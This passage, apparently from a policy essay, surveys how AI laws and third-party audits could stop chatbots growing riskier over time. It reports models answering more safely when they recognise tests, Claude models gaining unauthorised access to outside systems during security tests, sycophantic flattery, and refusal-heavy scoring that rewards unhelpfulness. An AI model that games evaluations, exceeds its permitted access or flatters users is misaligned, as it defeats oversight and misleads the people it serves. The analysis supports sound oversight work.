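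Systems already on sale by those dates stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit by then may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations. A vendor could sell its hiring system to one employer in November 2027 and the unchanged system to a thousand more in 2029, and people applying to those employers would lack the protection that the Act gives applicants who face a newer system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

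The original Act already had this exemption, but with an earlier cut-off. Postponing the rules therefore gave companies extra time, and every system launched in the additional 16 to 24 months may now also qualify for the exemption.

There are decent reasons to exempt old products. Vendors could not have designed them to meet standards that did not yet exist, and a sudden duty to comply might remove useful systems from hospitals. But the exemption depends on whether the design has changed, while what matters to an applicant is whether the risk has. An untouched system can become more dangerous, for example if employers start using it for jobs it was never tested on. Meanwhile, a vendor that redesigns its system to make it safer may have to comply with the whole regime for the first time. Legal 500 warns companies planning an early launch that a later significant change will bring their system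 within the Act's scope. Some vendors will therefore decide not to change the design.

The Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction) equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is awkward to apply to older systems because they never had an initial assessment.

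Other parts of the EU's AI Act are stricter on older products. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video had to start marking the output as artificial in August 2026. Systems already on sale were not exempt, but their providers had until 2 December to comply. The Act's bans also apply to systems of any age.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has no such exemption for products already on sale. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) lists harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being among the risks that OpenAI must now assess and reduce. These risks are much closer to what can go wrong for an ordinary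 subscriber than the AI Act's systemic risks are. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), such a service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before it deploys a function likely to have a critical impact on them. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. Adding advertisements or a longer memory might well require an assessment in advance, but a friendlier tone might not, because it is hardly a new function, in which case the company could wait for the yearly assessment.

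OpenAI will have to describe its risks each year and act on them, but it will not have to show that they are no higher than the year before. The experience of other platforms suggests that annual reports alone do not bring annual progress. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD examined how platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X had assessed risks to elections and public debate, and found no substantive change in the second set of reports, from November 2025. The risks themselves could still have risen or fallen while the wording of the reports stayed much the same.

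It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function are only some of its users, since many people chat without searching the web. The law covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one. If the Commission disagrees, a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT could fall outside the assessment unless the chatbot searched the web.

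The Digital Omnibus deals with the overlap between the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act (DSA). When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, regulators start with the DSA's risk assessments and audits. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

### Banned features

Legislators can also avoid measuring risk by banning the feature that causes it. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The main target is "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs.

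The ban covers more than apps made for that purpose. The provider of a general image generator also breaks the law if it is reasonably foreseeable that the system will produce such images, users can make it do so repeatedly without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must both prevent misuse and deal with misuse that the provider observes or hears about. A company whose filters once worked may therefore breach the ban later if it ignores reports of a way around them. Users break the law only if they use the system in order to make such images.

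A provider cannot defend itself by showing that its generator produces fewer such images than last year's version or a rival's. But the ban includes a small non-aggravation test for individual pictures. The ban does not cover edits to an existing intimate image if they expose no more of the body than the original and do not change the sexual activity shown. A user may brighten the picture or replace the background, but not remove a remaining piece of clothing. This test is easier to apply than a comparison of two levels of risk because anyone can put the two pictures side by side.

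The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* bans features that legislators consider unsafe for minors in AI companions, which are chatbots that keep up an ongoing relationship with a user. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the version that passed both houses, a companion may not suggest to someone under 18 that it is human, claim a personal relationship with them, or flatter them. Operators must also use some method to find out whether a user is a minor before providing certain features, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026).

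Earlier laws were milder. New York already required AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes it as following the New York requirements fairly closely.

A ban of this kind is almost automatically a standing duty. The operator breaks it on any day that it provides the feature, however old its companion is and whether or not it has just been updated. But the ban covers only the dangers on the list. A company could replace flattery with another way of keeping a lonely fifteen-year-old talking until two in the morning, and the ban would not cover the new method until legislators added it to the list.

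### Duties of care

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against harms it can foresee, including harms that no legislator thought of, so the law does not need to list each harm.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 imposes duties of this kind on search engines and on services where users share content. They must assess the risks of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, of content that harms children, and take proportionate measures to reduce them. They must also reassess the risks before significantly changing the service's design or operation. The Act covered existing services from the start, and they had to finish their first assessment of illegal content risks by March 2025.

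The UK's Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if, for example, it searches several websites or lets users share its output with each other on the service. A companion app that only talks to one person at a time may not be covered, although it is the type of product most like a close friend. In February 2026 the government said that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

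In November 2024, Australia's government announced a "digital duty of care" that would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Like the British ALARP principle, the duty could require a company to improve a product that is already safer than the baseline, and it could excuse an increase in risk that no reasonable step would have prevented.

### A company's own promises

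California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, which means the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The company must follow its framework, review it every year and publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

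The company decides what the framework promises. It may weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So a company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, but not simply by making its models more dangerous. A company that promises more runs a greater legal risk, even if it is more cautious than one that promises less.

The law does use a baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the type of general-purpose model that chatbots run on. A developer can therefore excuse its model's explanation of a poison by citing a library book, but not by citing a rival's chatbot. This pre-AI baseline guards against risk creep. It may weaken as the web fills with text copied from chatbots, since it is unclear whether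 such a page counts as another source.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law and removed this prohibition, which was the only part of either law that would have limited the risk itself.

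### Defective products

Under product liability law, a maker must pay compensation if a defect in its product hurts someone, but nobody has to assess the risk in advance. New Jersey's bill A5607 and the Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 both take this approach to AI.

Courts in American design-defect cases usually compare a product with a safer one the company could have made. Under New Jersey's statute, a maker can generally defend its design by showing that no practical alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. This test can be stricter than comparing a chatbot with its previous version, because a chatbot may be no worse than before and still lack an obvious safeguard. Under the statute, courts judge the alternatives as of when the product left the maker's control. That works for a ladder, but a chatbot that runs on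 its maker's servers never really leaves the maker's control, so it is unclear whether to judge its design as of the day of release or the day of the injury.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. A maker is responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, for as long as it controls the product. The directive applies only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It judges a product by the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. If every chatbot becomes a little less safe each year, courts will have to resist the argument that people now expect less safety.

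### Vagueness, free speech and federal override

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. New York's ban on flattering minors is clearly open to such a challenge. If an AI companion tells a twelve-year-old that her short story is wonderful, its operator may not know whether that is flattery, encouragement or an accurate review. The EU's rules contain similarly vague terms, such as a "material" increase in risk and "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

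Defenders can reply that judges have applied the standard of "reasonable care" to drivers and doctors for generations. Regulators can also explain vague terms. Under the recitals of the European Union's amending law, safeguards against nudification are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This helps, though "sufficiently" is also vague. The reply works better for safeguards than for flattery, because engineers can compare filters with the best available, while no profession has a standard for how much to praise a child. A numerical tolerance would answer the objection more fully, but for most harms nobody yet has the measurements to enforce one.

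Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States, because a chatbot's output is text and the First Amendment protects speakers against most government control of what they say. Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it is, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI companion. If higher courts decide that it is protected, laws aimed at what a companion says, like New York's, will be the hardest to defend.

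Duties to assess risks can also raise free-speech problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court kept on hold part of a Californian law that required online businesses to report on, and reduce, the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. The court thought this probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial matters and to act as censors for the state. A duty to report the risk of a cyberattack or a chemical weapon is easier to defend because it concerns physical harm rather than the merits of anyone's ideas. SB 53 is therefore safer from a free-speech challenge than a law modelled on the DSA, though the DSA covers far more of the harms users encounter.

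The EU says its bans interfere with free expression but are proportionate. According to the recitals, the nudification ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, exempts images made with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers whose systems have other purposes. This argument is strong for fake nudes, where the victim is a real person with rights. It would be weaker for a general rule against making any risk worse, which could cover political persuasion or bad advice.

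In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. One argument is that a single state should not regulate the whole country's commerce, but the Supreme Court rejected a broad version of it in 2023, when it upheld a California law that applied to pork from pigs raised in other states. Companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. That law fits chatbots poorly because they compose their own answers, and Ron Wyden, who co-wrote it, has said that it does not protect them.

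Congress could override state laws directly. Supporters argue that fifty different sets of rules would burden small companies most and that AI risks are national. Opponents reply that unless a federal law replaced the state ones, only the companies' own policies would remain. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal for a multi-year ban on state regulation of AI. Laws that protect children appear safest from an override, because Trump's order exempted them from the national legislation it called for. New York's ban on companion features is therefore among the state laws least likely to be overridden, though it is the most exposed to a free-speech challenge.

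### The nearest approaches

The EU's Code of Practice has the best test of whether a model increases risk. The test compares the model with a stated baseline, risk by risk, and the Code's other rules still apply after release. But the company makes the comparison itself, and if its model fails, it only loses some exemptions. The Code is also voluntary and covers only the most extreme risks from a few developers' models.

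The DSA has the broadest reach of the laws that already bind a major chatbot. It applies to ChatGPT in its current form, covers harm to minors and mental health, and requires a new assessment every year. However, it sets no baseline for judging whether a risk has worsened, and it may not cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. The British duties are similar but do not cover some companion apps.

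The bans on nudification and companion features are the firmest limits, because a company cannot weigh them against revenue. They apply to both old and new products, but only to harms that legislators have already named. SB 53 has a sensible baseline for one type of hazard, but its only limits on risk are those that companies set for themselves. The rules for high-risk systems will impose a serious continuing duty, but the systems that employers and banks already use will be exempt until their designs change.

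The EU could get much closer to such a requirement by combining two rules it already has. If the DSA's yearly assessment included a comparison like the one in the Code, OpenAI would have to show for each risk that ChatGPT was about as safe as a fixed earlier version, or reduce the risk before the next year. The Commission would have to choose that version, and it would need a better measure than benchmark scores, which are a poor guide to how a chatbot treats an unhappy teenager.

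## How compliance is audited

Companies mostly check their own products. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that even California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act depend mainly on self-assessment. A third-party audit is a check of a company's safety claims by a body independent of it. To find out whether a chatbot had stayed within its tolerance, auditors would have to do five things:

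1. Preserve the baseline version.
2. Run the same tests on the old version and the new one.
3. Watch how the new version behaves in live use.
4. Compare incidents and complaints from before and after the change.
5. Repeat all of this after every update.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe outside assessments of AI companies at the end of 2025 as one-off snapshots. They found that companies often updated their systems without letting assessors look again.

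### Keeping the old version

To learn how the January version of a chatbot answered questions about insulin, an auditor needs the saved model and the other parts of the system that affected its answers, as they were in January. Brundage and colleagues list things that can change a chatbot's behaviour while the model stays the same, including its hidden instructions, its filters, its memory of the user and the rules that send each question to one of several models. The company can save its own settings, but if the chatbot searches the web, the company can save search results only for questions that somebody thought to ask at the time.

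Companies also retire old models because running them takes up expensive chips, but they do not necessarily delete them. Belli recalls that OpenAI temporarily brought back a retired model in 2025 after some users complained about its successor. A rule could therefore require a company to keep its baseline version working, at some cost.

Comparing the current version of a product with a preserved older version can still be misleading. Suppose the January version gave 10 dangerous answers per thousand questions in January. In June somebody discovers a jailbreak, and by December the January version would give 25 and the current version gives 24. The current version looks slightly better in a side-by-side test, which isolates the effect of the engineers' changes, but the product has become more than twice as dangerous since January. Subscribers care about that change, so the auditor has to save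 the old results as well as the old version.

### The same tests for both versions

In November 2026 Anthropic told other developers that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that people designed. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's advice on building better tests. Scores can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions, or just reorder the answer choices. An auditor therefore has to keep these details, and the software that grades the answers, the same from one test to the next. If the auditor upgrades that software between January and December, it has to grade the January answers again.

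Some measures reward the wrong behaviour. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a test that counts refusals, though it would give no help to people in a crisis. Tests made up of single questions also miss harm that emerges only in longer conversations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use private tests and choose their own measures, which makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass.

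A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

If a model answers more safely when it recognises a test, an audit can rate a new version as safer than the old one when it is more dangerous. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 2% of risky questions in real use, recognises 10% of tests, and always answers safely when it does. It will score 1.8%. If the new version gives harmful answers to 4% of the same questions but recognises 60% of tests, it will score 1.6%, and so look slightly safer despite giving harmful answers twice as often in real use. Auditors can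 reduce the problem by drawing test questions from real conversations. With access to a model's internal workings, they can also look for signs that it is behaving differently because it recognises a test, though they cannot yet be sure of detecting this.

### Watching live use

Researchers can study a social media platform from outside, at least for public profiles, by recording what it shows people. But only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation, so outsiders have to ask users to donate theirs, which Belli calls difficult and time-consuming. The donors are also unlikely to be typical, since a teenager ashamed of what he tells a companion app will probably not volunteer.

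A company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. Belli lists three cases from social media. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. In 2023, Twitter ended free data access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta closed its public monitoring tool, CrowdTangle.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers who are independent of commercial interests a legal right to apply to a national regulator for non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines, to study systemic risks in the EU. The article now covers ChatGPT, though perhaps only the conversations in which it searches the web. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness. The law lets researchers compare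 this year's conversations with last year's, but it does not require anyone to do so.

Even an auditor with access to every conversation would struggle to tell whether a new version caused a change in dangerous answers. If the new version comes out in September, when students return to school, more of its users will be asking about exams and loneliness than in August. The best solution is to run the old and new versions at the same time and assign users to them at random. Technology companies already run experiments like this to learn which design keeps people using a product longer, and an auditor could have them count dangerous answers too.

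Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens conversations, which had weakened its protection against known chemical and biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security professionals, the company had missed the gap until then. A promise to keep safeguards robust, like Anthropic's, does not prevent such failures, because they can happen without any decision to weaken a safeguard. An auditor who read only the company's policies would also have missed the gap.

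### Incidents and complaints

Incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July, after AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

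The first list omitted one of the four known cases, even though the company had complete transcripts and strong reasons to look. Harm in ordinary use is harder to find because it usually happens after the user has closed the app. A man who takes the wrong dose may never connect his illness with the chatbot. The records may also have no category for some harms, since most organisations, according to Ziosi and colleagues, do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

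Complaints can even mislead auditors. The users who wanted OpenAI's retired model back felt betrayed by a change in tone. One of the changes was that the new model was less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree. An auditor who counted only complaints would have recorded this improvement as a worsening.

### After every update

Each check takes time, and products keep changing while it is under way. In November 2026 METR published its view of the risk from models that Anthropic had in July, sixteen weeks earlier. A chatbot that changes every three weeks would have had five updates in that time.

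Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically if an assumption fails. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in settings. This is the right design for an ongoing duty, but the software has to cover every setting that affects risk, and auditors may learn which settings those are only after something goes wrong.

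### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of companies whose AI is no more than a year behind the most capable systems. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

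Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. A company might submit its best-behaved chatbot while running a riskier version internally or for a business customer. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, as when a program links a chatbot to tools that let it send emails or run code. The audit would therefore cover models, products, computing hardware (unexplained chip use could point to a hidden model) and who makes decisions about safety.

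The proposal has four levels of assurance, and auditors at higher levels take less on trust:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can use | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
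| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to models' internal workings; logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems in whatever they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

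Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all of the most capable AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, auditors had done a few level 1 audits. They thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if companies and funders began investing heavily soon.

Level 1 is enough for a side-by-side test of a non-aggravation constraint, because auditors can query more than one version of the product. At level 2 they can also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. But a duty that applies throughout a product's life needs the continuous monitoring of level 3, because the lower levels can at best show that the product complied at the time of the audit.

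Auditors also need a rule to apply, since a company can follow its own policy while the risk rises. Existing rules are weakest on everyday harms to users. Brundage and colleagues compared their four kinds of risk with existing rules and found that company policies and the EU's Code of Practice only partly cover emergent social phenomena, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act omit them. Many companion apps would be exempt from these audits anyway, because the proposal excludes companies that only build products on other firms' models.

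Brundage and colleagues leave out structural risks, which arise as AI reshapes society. Their examples include people losing skills they hand over to AI, the transformation of the economy, and society coping less well with power cuts because it depends on AI. They want to focus on harms that can be directly linked to what a particular company did or failed to do, and a generation's decline in arithmetic, for example, can't be traced to one chatbot. They do not oppose auditing structural risks in some other way.

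This limit is sensible for a company's auditor, who cannot inspect a whole society. But it leaves a gap in any rule against making risks worse, because ecosystem risks such as dependence on AI can rise even when every product passes its audit. Brundage and colleagues tested their list of risks against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found that it covered everything except cases without very significant harm and cases that did not involve the most capable general-purpose systems. However, a gradual loss of skill doesn't happen on a particular day, so it would rarely be entered in such a database, and the test was unlikely to show that structural risks were missing.

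### What reviewers made of Anthropic's claims

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best record of how well a company's safety claims withstand outside review. The series began with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Brundage and colleagues count among the first level 1 audits. Anthropic showed the reviewers an unredacted draft.

Later reviewers have tended to agree that the risk is low but to doubt that Anthropic has shown it. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this rating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk had been low but considered it plausible that the July models had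 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The October 2026 review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and that Anthropic's methods might not have detected a higher risk. They rated Anthropic's monitoring lower than an outside reader would because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

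This kind of agreement offers little comfort under a standing duty, because a company can keep a good safeguard when it releases a stronger model, but a stronger model removes the protection that came from limited ability. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's own rating of this risk had already risen from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The risk had therefore increased by the company's own account, but nobody can tell from these ratings whether the increase was within a reasonable tolerance.

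Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they called relatively lightweight, solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. Two weeks later, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

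In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She considers this a deeper problem than redaction and argues that investigators should therefore concentrate on producing evidence. A numerical limit on risk would partly address the problem, since an auditor can check "no more than 12 dangerous answers per thousand" but not a claim that risk is "low".

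These reviews deal with catastrophes. They do not tell a subscriber whether Claude gives worse advice about medicines than it did a year ago.

### Two scorecards

Other outsiders have graded companies using mostly public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for each company's score on each criterion, so a company that objects to its score can identify the specific judgments it disputes.

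Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. The companies did worst on the mechanisms that an auditor would rely on. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

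SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that a company's framework may not reflect what it does, that they scored whether a commitment existed and not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A careful company that writes little down would score badly.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including the results of safety tests, protection for whistleblowers and military uses of AI. The evidence ran up to 3 June and included answers to a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned. The overall grades, with those from the previous edition in winter 2025, were:

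| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Four companies' scores fell, and only Meta's rose. Some of the change may come from two indicators that the institute added to the section on current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use. The lower scores therefore don't show that those four companies' products became more dangerous. Each expert also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the averages, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

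Anthropic came first in both studies, but that is weaker confirmation than it looks because one section of the index grades safety frameworks under the same four headings that SaferAI used. The field is also small, and two SaferAI researchers co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Robert Trager, one of the seven experts on the index's panel.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations and refusing payment for its evaluations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies have given METR access and tokens (credit for using their models), which it also uses for its own research.

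Auditors can have personal and professional ties to the companies they audit, as well as financial ones. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one co-author of METR's study of Anthropic's research received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and says its updated rules would require such a person to step aside. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company could not revoke. Gyges notes that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

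METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is decent evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger. Anthropic has promised to give six METR staff access like that of employees, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors act under laws that the bank cannot repeal, while METR works under an agreement with the company it examines. A non-aggravation constraint requires someone who can preserve the auditor's access after a bad report and someone who can act on the report.

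Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a friendly one. People moving between auditors and AI companies would face a waiting period. At level 3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that supervises accounting firms in the United States. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR. Such organisations would gain work from the scheme, though most of these rules would bind them too.

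The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for their own yearly audits. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous twelve months, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

As another check, Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge whether the evaluators had done a good job, and a company would gain less by hiring a friendly evaluator.

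### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies need to keep some information secret, because a description of how a filter works can help someone get round it and details of training methods can help a rival. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that nobody outside the company may see. The public would get a shortened report, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. Financial auditors already handle secrets in much the same way.

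METR's terms with Anthropic allow METR to tell readers that the company has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depend on the missing part. Readers still cannot check those conclusions, but they know when they are relying on METR's word. Audits of a non-aggravation constraint could drop much of this secrecy, because an auditor can publish how often each version of a product gave dangerous answers without revealing how the company built either one.

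Testing can itself cause harm. All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, and a setup mistake connected them to the open internet. Ryan reports that Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. Audit rules should therefore also cover auditors' own equipment, particularly where auditors switch off a model's safeguards.

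Cost is the most practical objection. At $300,000 for the cheapest level 1 audit, auditing each of seventeen updates a year would cost $5.1 million, about as much as continuous oversight at level 3. That is around 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but it could ruin a start-up. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower some of the cost, and they note that business customers and insurers could share one audit instead of each investigating a product. They also warn that if only careful companies pay for audits, careless competitors will have an advantage.

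## How commercial goals and competition weaken the constraint

A company that accepts a non-aggravation constraint can still pursue profit right up to the limit. Suppose that making a chatbot more agreeable also makes it give more dangerous answers, and that an update that adds x dangerous answers per thousand questions raises annual profit by 20x − x² million dollars. The gain peaks at $100 million when x = 10. If the constraint tolerates at most 2 additional dangerous answers per thousand questions, the company stops at x = 2 and gains $36 million. To earn more, it has to find an update that sells better at the same risk.

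A company that treats the limit as a cost instead weighs the expected fine against the profit from breaking it. If it expects a one-in-ten chance of detection and a fine of $300 million, breaking the limit costs it $30 million on average. Going all the way to x = 10 still leaves $70 million, so it breaks the rule. At that rate of detection, the fine would have to exceed $640 million to make obeying more profitable. A fixed fine also gives a company willing to pay it no reason to stop at a small breach.

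Few managers make this calculation openly. More often, a company counts its subscribers every day but rarely counts its product's harmful answers, and it exceeds the limit without anyone deciding to.

Competition makes restraint harder still. Here are invented yearly profits, in millions of dollars, for two chatbot companies that must each decide whether to keep their safeguards or relax them:

| | Beta keeps its safeguards | Beta relaxes them |
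|---|---|---|
| Alpha keeps its safeguards | Alpha 100, Beta 100 | Alpha 60, Beta 130 |
| Alpha relaxes them | Alpha 130, Beta 60 | Alpha 80, Beta 80 |

If Beta keeps its safeguards, Alpha earns 130 by relaxing its own and 100 by keeping them. If Beta relaxes its safeguards, Alpha earns 80 by relaxing and 60 by not relaxing. Alpha therefore earns more by relaxing, whatever Beta does, and the same is true for Beta. Both relax and earn 80, when both could have earned 100 by keeping their safeguards. The 20 that each loses represents lawsuits and wary customers. The table doesn't include the harm to everyone else.

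If companies were certain to be penalized more than $30 million for relaxing the constraint, both would keep it. Neither would pay the penalty, and both would be richer than without the rule, so a company can sincerely lobby for a rule that it will not follow alone.

The companies also face this choice every year, so each can threaten to relax its safeguards permanently if the other does. A company that relaxes first then gains 30 once and loses 20 in every later year, which isn't worthwhile if it values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's. But the threat works only if companies can see each other's safeguards. If a breach goes unnoticed for two years, the threshold rises to about 77%, and a company that expects one winner to take the whole market soon may not value future profit that highly.

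All of this depends on the 130, the assumption that weaker safeguards win customers.

### The thumbs-up button

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of how this happened.

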